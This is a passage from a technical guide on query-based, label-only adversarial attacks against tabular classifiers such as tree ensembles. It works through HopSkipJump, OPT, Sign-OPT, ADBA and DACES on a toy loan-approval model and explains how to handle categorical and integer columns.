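4. Bisect back towards the original row. The result is the boundary row for the next iteration.

The third stage moves the row further from the original. This helps because the line back to the original then crosses the decision boundary closer to the original than before.

To estimate the normal, the attack draws a random unit vector u_b for each probe and queries x_t + δu_b. It sets φ_b to +1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it isn't, then averages:

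(1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

The average adds the directions of adversarial probes and subtracts the directions of the others. Components along the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves the component normal to it.

Bisection always stops slightly inside the adversarial region, so more than half of the probes usually come back adversarial. Any chance imbalance in their directions then distorts the average. To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues subtract the mean label φ̄, which they call a baseline:

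(1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

Four probes on the income boundary of the loan model show the difference. The true normal there is (1, 0), meaning more income and no change in debt. Suppose the probe directions are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the model approves the first three. The plain average points 14 degrees away from the true normal because the approved probes lean towards higher debt. The mean label is 0.5, so subtracting it gives each approved probe a weight of 0.5 and the refused one a weight of −1.5, which reduces the error to 5 degrees.

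The error also grows with the number of columns, which gives tables an advantage over images. At a flat boundary, 100 probes typically give a direction that is about 28 degrees off in a table with 20 columns. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the direction is about 82 degrees off, which is not far from a random direction along the boundary.

The attack starts with 100 probes and uses 100√t in iteration t, so later estimates are less noisy. A budget of 1,000 queries allows about five iterations, and 25,000 queries allow about fifty.

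Chen and colleagues also prove a convergence result for an attacker who knows the exact gradient of the model's score. If that gradient changes smoothly and is never close to zero on the boundary, and the steps shrink slightly faster than 1/√t, the search approaches a point where the line to the original row meets the boundary at right angles. The nearest point on a smooth boundary has this property, but so do other points, including local minima of the distance.

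For L∞ distance, the attack uses only the sign of each component of the estimate and steps by the same amount in every column. To return to the boundary, it caps the change in every column at a common limit and adjusts that limit by bisection.

### The search on the loan model

The point with income 50 and debt 12.5 is offset from the original row by (2, −0.75) in scaled units. The table shows HopSkipJump's steps from that point, assuming it uses the exact normal (1, 0) and bisects exactly.

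| Iteration | Step along the normal | Row after the step (income, debt) | Row after bisection | Scaled offset | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50, 12.5 | (2, −0.75) | 2.136 |
| 1 | 2.136 | 71.4, 12.5 | 50, 16.4 | (2, −0.363) | 2.033 |
| 2 | 1.437 | 64.4, 16.4 | 50, 17.9 | (2, −0.211) | 2.011 |

In the first iteration, the step roughly doubles the income offset and leaves the debt unchanged. Bisection then shrinks both offsets by the same proportion until income is back at 50, which roughly halves the debt offset. Every later iteration shrinks the debt offset again, and the distance converges to 2.00.

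The search never reaches the debt row at 1.20, even though it was allowed to edit debt, because the exact normal points along the income axis everywhere on the income boundary.

The debt offset also never reaches exactly zero. After ten iterations and more than 2,200 probes, the debt is still about 130 currency units below its original value. Setting debt back to 20 would remove that edit and take one extra query. The column-by-column refinement in the attack by Kazoom and colleagues takes a similar approach and needs at most K × d queries for d columns and K attempts per column. A tester can add a similar pass after HopSkipJump, which is especially useful when the number of edited columns matters.

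### Results on image networks

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump in 2019 on image classifiers, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a limit of 25,000 queries per image. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, except for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where they used 100. The median Euclidean distances for untargeted attacks were:

| Dataset and network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
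|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), small convolutional network | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet), ResNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

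HopSkipJump was far ahead of the Boundary Attack at small query budgets. By 20,000 queries the gap on the digits had almost closed, so needing fewer queries accounts for much of HopSkipJump's advantage. The Boundary Attack might have closed more of the gap on photographs with a longer run, since its original tests used many more predictions.

Targeted attacks were harder than untargeted ones. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from starting at an arbitrary image of the target class, which may leave the search in a bad local minimum.

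They also tested the settings on CIFAR-10. A step of distance/√t worked best among the rules they tried, and fixed step lengths did poorly. Neither experiment used tabular data.

### The Tangent Attack

HopSkipJump steps straight out along the normal to the boundary. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* proves that a slanted step does better if the boundary is flat. Its Tangent Attack uses a hemisphere of radius R, centred on the current boundary row and bulging into the adversarial region. Among all lines from the original row that meet this hemisphere, the one that crosses the boundary closest to the original row is tangent to the hemisphere. The attack moves to the point of tangency and bisects from there.

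The touching point lies in the plane that contains the original row, the current row and the normal, so a short formula gives it for any number of columns. The attack first tries R = distance/√t and halves R until the touching point is adversarial. It estimates the normal the same way HopSkipJump does.

At income 50 and debt 12.5, two halvings reduce R from 2.14 to 0.53. The touching point has income 50.6 and debt 17.8, and bisection ends at income 50 and debt 17.9. The distance is now 2.011, which HopSkipJump took two iterations to reach. Both attacks are converging to the same local minimum, at a distance of 2.00.

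On four ImageNet networks, the Tangent Attack cut the mean distance of targeted attacks by 11% to 20% compared with HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries. For untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries, the two differed by about 2% at most, and on one network HopSkipJump was slightly better. Ma and colleagues found that starting with 30 probes worked better than starting with 100, while five were too few. A table with 20 columns needs fewer probes for the same accuracy, so a smaller starting number is probably worth trying there too.

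The proof relies on the boundary being flat near the current row. For deep networks, Ma and colleagues point to evidence that the boundary is smooth and curves gently. Where it curves more, they either shrink the hemisphere or replace it with a taller, narrower half-ellipsoid. A tree ensemble's boundary has flat stretches, where the assumption holds, but it fails at the corners where two stretches meet. Shrinking the hemisphere doesn't help at a corner, because a corner has the same shape at every scale.

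### Flat faces and corners in tree ensembles

Each split in an ordinary decision tree tests a single column, so the splits of an ensemble of these trees cut the space of rows into boxes, and every flat face of the decision boundary is perpendicular to one column's axis. In the loan model, the boundary for renters has one face at income 50 and another at debt 8, and the two meet at a corner.

HopSkipJump works well in the middle of a face because it needs only a boundary that looks flat at the scale of the probes. Its theory assumes a smooth score, however, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "gradient direction" needs another definition for a random forest. The method works less well when other faces are nearby, and the probe radius δ then matters a great deal.

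Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance before the latest bisection, divided by the number of columns. For an image with 3,072 values, that is about 0.03% of the distance. For a table with 20 numeric columns it is 5%, and for the loan model it is half. (An appendix gives a formula that works out ten times larger, so it is worth checking which radius a particular implementation uses.)

In the earlier example with income 50 and debt 12.5, even half the distance after bisection gives a radius of 1.07, while the debt threshold is only 0.45 away. So some probes with incomes below 50 get approved because their debt falls below 8. Averaged over a very large number of probes, the estimated normal is (0.84, −0.54), which leans about 33 degrees towards lower debt. The first iteration then ends at income 50 and debt 10, which is 2.24 from the original row and further away than where the iteration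 began.

The error helps in this case. The next iteration crosses the corner and lands on the debt face, and from there the search descends to 1.20. With exact normals it would have stayed at 2.00. This is luck, because the same error could have pulled the search away from the better solution if the neighbouring face had required the larger change.

A much smaller radius gives an accurate normal for the face that the row is on, but no information about thresholds beyond the probes' reach. If the radius is smaller than the gap that bisection left, every probe gets the same label, so the baseline cancels them all and the estimate is zero. No single radius is right for every ensemble, so a tester can run the attack with several and keep the closest row.

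The Boundary Attack also works poorly at corners. Suppose the current row sits at the thresholds of ten columns, and the new label holds only while all ten stay on their present side. A small random step succeeds only if it moves none of them back across their thresholds, which happens about once in 1,024 tries. The attack then reduces δ, because it adjusts δ to keep about half of the steps successful. That doesn't improve the odds, because a shorter step is just as likely to move one of the ten columns the wrong way.

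Even an attack that follows the boundary perfectly can fail to move from one face to another. On the loan model, the path from the income row to the debt row runs through the corner at income 50 and debt 8. The distance rises from 2.00 to 2.33 before falling to 1.20, so an attack that accepts only closer rows will not take that path. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate the same problem with three small trees and two columns. They argue that searching only a small neighbourhood misses the better solution, while a large one contains too many boxes to check.

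Changing one column at a time can miss smaller changes that flip the label, because several columns together may determine whether a row reaches a given leaf. Zhang and colleagues tested a column-by-column search with full knowledge of the trees. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, it reached an average distance of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for a search that could change several columns at once by moving to another leaf of one tree. The gap was much smaller on HIGGS, a large table of particle-physics data, where the distances were 0.011 and 0.009. A column-by-column pass is therefore a poor substitute for a wider search, though it is good for refining a result.

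Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on one tree ensemble, a random forest that classified handwritten digits after turning each pixel into 0 or 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. This supports their claim that the attack can work without a smooth boundary, but it doesn't show how close 3 is to the minimal perturbation, because they had no exact value to compare it with.

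Zhang and colleagues had one. They ran HopSkipJump on boosted trees and compared it with an exact solver that knows the structure of the trees. They scaled all columns to lie between 0 and 1 and tested both ordinary models and models trained to resist small edits. The average L∞ distances were:

| Data | Ordinary model: HopSkipJump | Exact minimum | Ratio | Resistant model: HopSkipJump | Exact minimum | Ratio |
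|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.256 | 0.222 | 1.2 | 0.405 | 0.401 | 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.078 | 0.056 | 1.4 | 0.123 | 0.112 | 1.1 |
| ijcnn | 0.043 | 0.031 | 1.4 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 1.4 |
| Forest cover | 0.074 | 0.028 | 2.6 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 1.8 |
| HIGGS | 0.012 | 0.004 | 3.0 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 1.8 |
| Web spam | 0.023 | 0.0008 | 29 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 2.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.117 | 0.014 | 8.4 | 0.389 | 0.270 | 1.4 |

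On the breast cancer and diabetes data, the two smallest datasets, HopSkipJump came fairly close to the minimum. On web spam, it overstated the ordinary model's robustness by a factor of about 29. The ratios for the ordinary models on forest cover, HIGGS and digits are less precise, because the solver was so slow that its averages cover only 50 rows, while most of the HopSkipJump averages cover 500. None of these tests excluded invalid rows, so the exact figures are minima over all numeric inputs.

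The size of HopSkipJump's error also varies between models, which distorts comparisons. On web spam, the resistant training roughly doubled the distance to the boundary as measured with HopSkipJump, but the exact minimum distance rose about nineteenfold. On forest cover, the improvement was 8% when measured with HopSkipJump and about 60% when measured with the exact solver. In both cases, HopSkipJump alone would have greatly understated the effect of the training.

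## Searching over directions instead of points

HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack repeatedly move an adversarial row. OPT, which Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, instead searches over directions from the original row. It measures how far the row must move in a given direction before the label changes, then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance.

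A direction θ has one number per numeric column, and only the proportions matter. With x for the original row, the distance to the boundary is:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x)

Every adversarial row lies in some direction from the original, so the lowest value of g is the minimal perturbation. On the loan model, with housing fixed at "rent", money divided by 10 and Euclidean distance, g takes these values:

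| Direction (income, debt) | Row where the label changes | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50, 20 | 2.00 |
| (2, −0.75) | 50, 12.5 | 2.14 |
| (2, −1.2) | 50, 8 | 2.33 |
| (1, −1) | 42, 8 | 1.70 |
| (0, −1) | 30, 8 | 1.20 |
| (−1, 1) | none | no value |

The model's output is a step function, but g changes gradually as the direction turns. OPT avoids the problem that Rajhans and Khawarev found with ZOO on boosted trees because it compares distances instead of model outputs, and distances usually differ even when two directions reach the same flat face.

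### Measuring g and its slope

To measure g in a new direction, OPT queries rows at regular steps outward until the label changes, then bisects between the last two rows. Along (2, −0.75) with steps of 0.5, the loan model refuses the first four rows and approves the one at 2.5. Nine halvings then locate the boundary to within 0.001, for a total of 14 queries. Bisection from a distant starting row can find a later crossing on the line. Searching outward finds the first one, though it can miss an approved stretch shorter than a step.

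After a small change in direction, the distance to the decision boundary is usually close to the old one. OPT therefore starts at the old distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, and then bisects the interval between the last two distances.

To estimate the slope of g, the attack draws a random vector u and computes

[(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] u

with β set to 0.005. It averages this over 20 random vectors and moves θ the opposite way, using a line search to choose the step length. For the loan example, scale (2, −0.75) to length 1 and let u be the unit vector at right angles to it that points back towards the original debt. The distance falls from 2.1360 to 2.1320, so the slope along u is about −0.8 and the attack turns θ towards u.

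That difference of 0.004 is only 40 currency units, so the bisection must be much finer than that. Measuring the difference to within 1% takes about a dozen queries per random vector, so one slope estimate with 20 vectors takes roughly 240, not counting the line search.

OPT still needed fewer queries than the Boundary Attack on image networks. On handwritten digits, it reached an average distance of 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. Each average covers 100 images.

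### Sign-OPT: one query per comparison

Most of OPT's queries go into measuring how much a change in direction changes the distance to the boundary. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single query is enough to tell whether the distance gets shorter. The attack moves the current distance g(θ) along the new direction and checks the label there. If the label has changed, the boundary lies at or before that point, so the distance along the new direction is at most g(θ).

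Along the current direction, (2, −0.75), the distance to the decision boundary is 2.136. Moving the same distance along (1, 0) gives an income of 51.4 and a debt of 20. The model approves that point, so the boundary is closer along (1, 0). Moving 2.136 along (2, −1) gives an income of 49.1 and a debt of 10.4, which the model refuses, so the boundary is farther away in that direction, at 2.24.

Sign-OPT tests 200 small random turns this way. It gives each random vector a weight of −1 if the turn shortened the distance and +1 if it did not, averages the weighted vectors, and moves θ in the direction opposite to that average. It then measures g once more by bisection. Sign-OPT uses one query per random vector, compared with the 240 queries OPT used for 20 vectors in the loan example.

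This works only if the distance is measured precisely. If the measurement is 0.01 too large, any turn that lengthens the true distance by less than 0.01 also passes the test as an improvement.

The average Euclidean distances on image networks, again over 100 images per dataset, were:

| Images | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14,000 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
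| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.77 | 2.99 |

A variant called SVM-OPT looks for a slope that agrees with all 200 signs instead of averaging them, but it performed about the same as Sign-OPT. HopSkipJump also averages random vectors according to labels. It probes all around a boundary row, while Sign-OPT probes at a fixed distance from the original row. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that the two methods performed about the same, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original row.

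### Kinks and jumps on tree ensembles

The OPT paper describes g as usually continuous and illustrates this with a small boosted-tree model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who used OPT to test tree models in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, call the distance "usually smooth within a local region". This is right as long as the search stays on one face. If the face is an income threshold at a scaled distance t, then

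g(θ) = t‖θ‖ / θ_income

which is smooth and reaches its minimum when every other component of θ is zero. At the edges of a face, g can have a kink or a jump.

The loan model approves renters for high income or low debt, so a line from the original row stops at whichever threshold it meets first. g rises to 2.33 where the two thresholds meet and has local minima of 2.00 and 1.20 on either side. From (2, −0.75), small turns lead down to 2.00. A turn towards lower debt must exceed 13.6 degrees before Sign-OPT's test reports an improvement on that side. Searching over directions therefore does not remove either local minimum, and the result still depends on the starting direction, as Xiao and colleagues found when they ran Sign-OPT from many directions.

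If the lender required both an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 8, the line would have to pass both thresholds. The kink at (2, −1.2) would then be the bottom of a V, and the best direction. The slope doesn't fade near the bottom of a V as it does in a smooth valley, so a search with fixed steps keeps overshooting. At the bottom, the lender refuses every row at the same distance in a slightly different direction. All 200 signs are then +1, so Sign-OPT's estimate is an average of random vectors and no longer gives any guidance, though the line search can reject the resulting step.

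A jump in g occurs when a turning line passes the corner of an isolated approved region. Suppose the model also approved renters with income from 38 to 40 and debt from 18 to 22. Along (1, 0), g would be 0.8. As the direction turns towards higher debt, g rises to 0.82 at 14 degrees, then jumps to 2.06 because the line now misses the region. Moving out by 1% at a time, OPT would need 93 queries just to bracket the boundary again.

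Such regions also make Sign-OPT's answers less reliable. If the current direction is (1, −1), with a distance of 1.70, the test of (1, 0) queries income 47. The label there is still "refused", so the test reports that (1, 0) is longer, although the small approved region begins at a distance of 0.8. Only an answer of "longer" can be wrong, and this happens when the line crosses an approved region before the tested point.

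The convergence proofs for both attacks assume that the slope of g changes smoothly. Cheng, Le and colleagues say their argument extends to functions with kinks, though the search then needs more iterations, but the argument doesn't cover functions with jumps. Even for a smooth g, the proofs guarantee only that the search reaches a point where the slope is close to zero, which may be a poor local minimum.

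### OPT on boosted trees

Cheng, Le and colleagues also ran OPT on boosted trees trained with LightGBM. One model classified the HIGGS particle-physics table, and the other classified handwritten digits. The average Euclidean distances fell as they allowed more queries:

| Data | 4,000–5,000 queries | 11,000–12,000 queries | 30,000–32,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.170 |
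| Handwritten digits | 0.611 | 0.558 | 0.551 |

The attack works on trees, but these results don't show how well, because the test didn't compare it with another attack or with the exact minimum. On HIGGS, the last increase in queries still cut the distance by 22%, so the search probably hadn't finished. On the digits, the distance had nearly levelled off, but that also happens when a search is stuck at a local minimum.

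Later results on tree models are mixed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran an L∞ version of OPT on XGBoost models and described its distances as comparable to those from an exact solver. Zhang and colleagues found that Sign-OPT's L∞ distance on a boosted tree model for digits was about 14 times the exact minimum. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the attacks and models differ, but the second is reason enough to check a direction search on trees before trusting it.

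### ADBA: comparing directions without locating the boundary

More recent attacks try to save queries by measuring g less often. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the convergence of the OPT attacks. ADBA, by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), builds instead on the attack from *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020).

Both ADBA and RayS use L∞ distance and consider only directions in which every column moves up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of +1s and −1s. The attack makes one candidate by flipping the signs in one half of the list and another by flipping the signs in the other half. It keeps the better direction and moves on to quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

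RayS measures the distance along promising candidates by bisection, which takes about 10 queries each. ADBA compares the two candidates at a shared distance r:

1. It starts with r at the value recorded for the best direction so far. If neither candidate changes the label there, it keeps the old direction.
2. If only one candidate changes the label, that candidate wins, and the attack records r as its approximate distance.
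3. If both change the label, r is too large to separate them, so the attack lowers it. If both fail at a later value, it raises r again.

The basic version sets each new r to the midpoint of the remaining interval. A refined version, ADBA-md, instead uses the median of an estimated distribution of boundary distances. If the two candidates' distances are independent draws from that distribution, each test has a 50% chance of separating them, so a comparison takes two tests on average, or four queries. In practice, ADBA-md used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round.

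Wang and colleagues tested the attacks only on images. They took 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of six networks and allowed 10,000 queries and a change of at most 0.05 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Success rate across the networks | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9–25% | 1,473–3,374 |
| Sign-OPT | 18–43% | 2,253–3,944 |
| HopSkipJump | 13–30% | 589–1,891 |
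| RayS | 99–100% | 470–1,244 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5–100% | 198–686 |

The comparison with RayS is the most informative because both attacks search the same set of directions. The L∞ limit gives both an advantage over attacks that have to find those directions among all possible ones.

ADBA does not appear to have a published test on tabular data, and several of its features would need to change. It stops once r is within the permitted limit, so it can produce an attack success rate but doesn't try to find the smallest perturbation. A tester who wants a distance would have to remove that limit and bisect along the final direction. The published procedure also runs out of blocks to flip quickly. With 16 columns, it has tried every block, down to single columns, after 15 comparisons, or about 60 queries at the average rate.

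Ties are another problem. On the loan model, (1, −1) and (−1, −1) both reach approval at exactly 1.2 because only the debt threshold matters, so no value of r can separate them. Starting from r = 2, the basic version would halve the interval 18 times, using 36 queries, before reaching its tolerance of 0.00001. Such ties should be common in tree ensembles, where flipping a column's sign often leaves the distance unchanged, so the average of four queries probably won't hold for them.

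ADBA also changes every column. Along (1, −1), it would raise the applicant's income to 42 and cut debt to 8, although cutting the debt alone would flip the label. The extra edit doesn't increase the L∞ distance, but a tester who cares how many columns changed would need to undo it afterwards.

### DACES: evolving a population of edits

Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) present DACES in the workshop paper *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*. DACES uses an optimiser called CMA-ES to evolve whole edits, each with a direction and a length, without estimating a slope or using bisection. In each generation, the optimiser draws a population of edits, usually 23, from a normal distribution. It ranks them by Euclidean length, with a large penalty for any that leave the label unchanged, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones.

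DACES keeps the distribution centred on the original input and widens it each generation until adversarial samples appear. This resembles OPT's outward search, but DACES tries many directions at once.

To save queries, DACES queries only the shortest of the 23 edits in each generation while the population is far from the boundary, and treats the longer ones as adversarial too. Once the shortest edit fails to change the label, the attack starts querying the six or so most influential edits, and near the boundary it queries all 23. This allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries. The initial shortcut could fail on a tree ensemble with isolated adversarial regions, because a short edit may land inside a small region that longer edits miss.

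Duwe and colleagues tested DACES only on image networks, with 200 images per network and 30,000 queries per image. They scored each attack by the area under its curve of distance against queries, where lower is better. On seven ImageNet networks, the better of two DACES versions averaged 146,000, ahead of HopSkipJump at 186,000. On four networks for the smaller CIFAR-100 images, DACES averaged 40,800 and came third, behind HopSkipJump at 36,100 and the geometric attack CGBA at 32,000.

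The ImageNet comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the team automatically tuned the settings of DACES to minimise this same area, while the rival attacks ran with their published settings (Duwe 2026, supplement). The claim to be the first to use the original CMA-ES with labels alone needs qualifying, since *EvolBA* (2024) had already used CMA-ES in this setting.

Testers can find smaller edits by combining attacks. When the smallest edit from any of the five attacks was used for each ImageNet image, the average distance was 1.44. Without DACES, it rose to 2.26. An attack can be worth running even where it isn't the best on average, because it may find smaller edits on inputs where the others get stuck.

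DACES doesn't appear to have a published test on tables either. It adapts each value's spread separately, because tracking how every pair of values should vary together is impractical for an image with 150,528 values. That compromise would be unnecessary for a table with 20 numeric columns, which needs only a 20-by-20 matrix. The optimiser could then learn to move income and debt together.

### When to search over directions

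Searching over directions is most useful when a tester wants to screen many edits with one query each. Suppose HopSkipJump has stopped at the income row, 2.00 away. The tester can pick a random direction and query the row at distance 2.00 along it. On the two numeric columns of the loan model, about 30% of directions give an approved row at that distance, and all of these rows have a debt below 8. Bisection along any of these directions gives a closer row, and a new search can start from there.

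Random directions soon become inefficient as columns are added. With 18 more columns that the model ignores, only about one random direction in 500 would work. For trees, it makes sense to try each column on its own first, once upwards and once downwards. That takes 40 queries for 20 columns, and the query that lowers only debt succeeds. These tests miss label flips that require changing several columns together, so random directions or a population search like DACES are still worth trying afterwards.

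There is little reason to prefer Sign-OPT to HopSkipJump for refining a row that is already near the boundary. The two needed similar numbers of queries on images, and HopSkipJump came closer to the exact minimum on the boosted digits model of Zhang and colleagues. Walking along the boundary is also more natural when the attacker wants a rare label and already has a row with that label, because the walk starts in the right region, while most lines from the original row may never reach it.

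## Handling categorical and integer features

Every search described so far relies on rows that lie between two other rows. Income and debt can take intermediate values, but the loan form has no entry halfway between "rent" and "own".

One-hot encoding makes categories numeric, but the midpoint between the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither category. Most classifiers will still label such a row because they accept any numbers, so the invalid value can go unnoticed.

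Suppose the loan model stores housing in one column, with 0 for "rent" and 1 for "own", and its tree counts anything above 0.3 as "own". An attack that treats the column as an ordinary number stops at income 36, debt 20 and housing just above 0.3. As in the other loan examples here, we measure the change by Euclidean distance, with money divided by 10 and a full change of housing counted as 1. The size of the change is then 0.67, but it would be 0.92 if the tree's cut-off were 0.7. Since real applicants only have housing values of 0 or 1, both trees would classify any real applicant the same way, so the difference in size doesn't reflect a difference in robustness.

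### Searching in the encoded space and rounding

The simplest remedy is to search as if every column were continuous and then round the result. If the cut-off is 0.3, housing rounds down to "rent". The model refuses a renter with an income of 36, so rounding undoes the label change. If the cut-off is 0.7, housing rounds up to "own" and the model still approves the applicant, but the size of the change rises from 0.92 to 1.17. In the intrusion tests by Silva and colleagues, this kind of repair after the search eliminated most of the Boundary Attack's successes.

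Rounding each row before querying it is safer, because the classifier then labels only rows with legal values. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, round during the search. For a one-hot group, they set the column with the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0.

The drawback is that small steps usually leave the category unchanged. From (1, 0), a random step changes "rent" to "own" only if it raises the second column by over 1 relative to the first. If the step in each column has a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about 8% of the time. At 0.2, it happens about once in 5,000 steps. The Boundary Attack usually shortens its steps as it converges, so it eventually stops changing categories and adjusts only the numeric features.

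The distance measure also works against category swaps, because a numeric edit that fools the model may add far less distance than the fixed amount a swap adds (*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, 2025). An attack that accepts only rows closer to the original will therefore reject most swaps before it can reduce the numeric edits.

Rounding also causes a problem for bisection, because the category switches somewhere along the line. For example, a starting row might have income 70, debt 5 and "own". Halfway to the original row, income is 50, debt is 12.5 and housing is tied between "own" and "rent". If the tie goes to "rent", the model approves the row, since 50 is just enough for a renter. All rows closer to the original on this line have "rent" and lower incomes, so the model refuses them. The search stops at (50, 12.5, rent), a change of size 2.14.

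If the tie goes to "own", the search stops at the same income and debt, but the unnecessary housing change raises the size to 2.36. The largest-value rule doesn't settle ties, and many implementations take the first tied column, so column order can affect the result.

Bisection may stop at a point that is not near any numeric threshold. In a search from (60, 5, own), the halfway row has income 45 and "rent", and the model refuses it. Just beyond halfway, housing switches to "own" and the model approves. Bisection stops there, at a size of 1.95, although an owner needs an income of only 36 for approval. Running bisection again with housing fixed at "own" reduces the size to 1.20.

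### Whole numbers

Integer columns are easier to handle than categorical ones because their values have an order. If income is recorded in whole thousands, bisection between 30 and 60 takes five queries and ends with two neighbouring values, 49 and 50, that get different labels. The search needs no stopping tolerance, and the result for that column is exact.

Searching over fractional values and then rounding can fail here too. A tree that separates incomes of 35 and 36 can put its threshold anywhere between them. If the threshold is at 35.2, a continuous search stops there, and rounding to 35 turns the approval back into a refusal. Rounding away from the original value gives 36 and keeps the approval in this case, but adds up to one unit of change per column. When several columns interact, rounding this way can still change the label, so the attack has to query the rounded row.

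Rounding also erases small steps in integer columns with few values, such as a number of dependants recorded as 1 or 2. If HopSkipJump's probes all round to the same row, the attack can't use their labels to estimate which direction to move. It needs to change such columns by at least one unit, or treat them as categories and try each value in turn.

### Holding the starting row's categories

The attack can fix the categories at the starting row's values and search only the numeric features, instead of letting the categories switch along the line. It bisects from (70, 5, own) towards (30, 20, own), which has the original row's income and debt but the starting row's housing.

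The attack should first query (30, 20, own), since this row differs from the original and may have a different label. If the model approved it, changing housing alone would be enough, for a size of 1. The loan model refuses it, so bisection can proceed, and it reaches the owners' threshold at (36, 17.75, own), with a size of 1.19. Resetting the debt to 20 takes one more query and reduces the size to 1.17.

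This takes only one more query than ordinary bisection and keeps the categories valid throughout. But the result depends on the starting row's categories. A search that starts at (60, 20, rent) and keeps "rent" fixed ends at 2.00, no matter how many queries it uses.

Holding categorical values fixed can also keep changes that aren't needed. From (30, 5, own), the numeric search ends at (30, 8, own), at a distance of 1.56. The change in debt alone is enough for approval, so changing housing back to "rent" reduces the distance to 1.20. In a table with many categorical columns, a distant starting row may differ from the original in most of them. If it differs in eight and each counts 1, the distance can't fall below √8, or about 2.83, until the attack restores some of the original values.

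### Alternating swaps with numeric search

An attack can also change a category, search the numeric features again, and keep the swap only if the final row is closer to the original. For example, the row (50, 20, rent) is at distance 2.00 from the original. Changing housing to "own" raises the distance to 2.24, but lowering the income to 36 then reduces it to 1.17. The attack must judge the swap after the numeric search, because it would reject this one if it judged earlier.

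A full numeric search after every swap is expensive, but one query can rule out many of them. If the current size is s and the swap costs c, the numeric edits may have a length of at most

√(s² − c²)

for the new row to be no farther away than the old one. In the example, s is 2 and c is 1, which leaves 1.73 for the numeric edits. The attack shortens the income change to that length and queries (47.3, 20, own). The model approves it, so a closer row exists along this line, and bisection will find it. If c is at least as large as s, the swap can't help and needs no query.

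In a small table, an attack can test every swap of a single category. The German credit data that Cartella and colleagues used has 13 categorical columns with 54 categories in total. Each application already has one category per column, so there are 41 possible single swaps, and testing them all along the current numeric direction takes 41 queries. There are 751 ways to change the categories in two columns at once, and about 35 million combinations of categories overall.

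The one-query test can miss an improvement if the numeric features have to change in a different direction after the swap. The debt row (30, 8, rent) has size 1.20, and a swap leaves 0.66 for numeric edits. Using this on debt gives (30, 13.4, own), which the model classifies as a refusal. Using it on income gives (36.6, 20, own), which it classifies as an approval. The search therefore has to try new numeric directions with each swap, at least for the columns most likely to matter.

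A search that tests one swap at a time can miss two swaps that help only together. Suppose a lender has a lower income threshold for applicants who own their home and have a permanent job. For a renter on a temporary contract, neither change alone lowers the threshold. Testing all pairs of swaps solves this and is practical for a table the size of the German credit data, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of possible swaps.

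### The order in which columns go back

After any of these searches, the attack can move one column at a time back towards its original value and keep each change that leaves the new label in place. The order affects the result. Take (60, 20, own):

- **Housing first.** The model approves (60, 20, rent), so housing returns to "rent". Income can then fall only to 50, and the search ends at 2.00.
- **Income first.** Income falls to 36. Returning housing to "rent" would now lose the approval, so the search ends at (36, 20, own), at 1.17.

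Both results are local minima, and neither order is always better. If changing the housing value counted as 2 instead of 1, the housing-first result would stay at 2.00 and the income-first result would rise to 2.09.

The order also matters when the attack adds edits to the original row instead of removing them. The attack copies values from the starting row into the original row, one differing column at a time. The first row in this sequence has the original label and the last has the new one, so at least one added column must flip the label. Bisection can find such a column without needing values halfway between categories, because it only chooses rows from the sequence. If that column is numeric, ordinary bisection on its value then finds the threshold where the label flips.

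From (70, 5, own), this method gives:

| Order of the columns | First approved row | After bisecting the last column added | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70, 20, rent | 50, 20, rent | 2.00 |
| Debt first | 30, 5, rent | 30, 8, rent | 1.20 |
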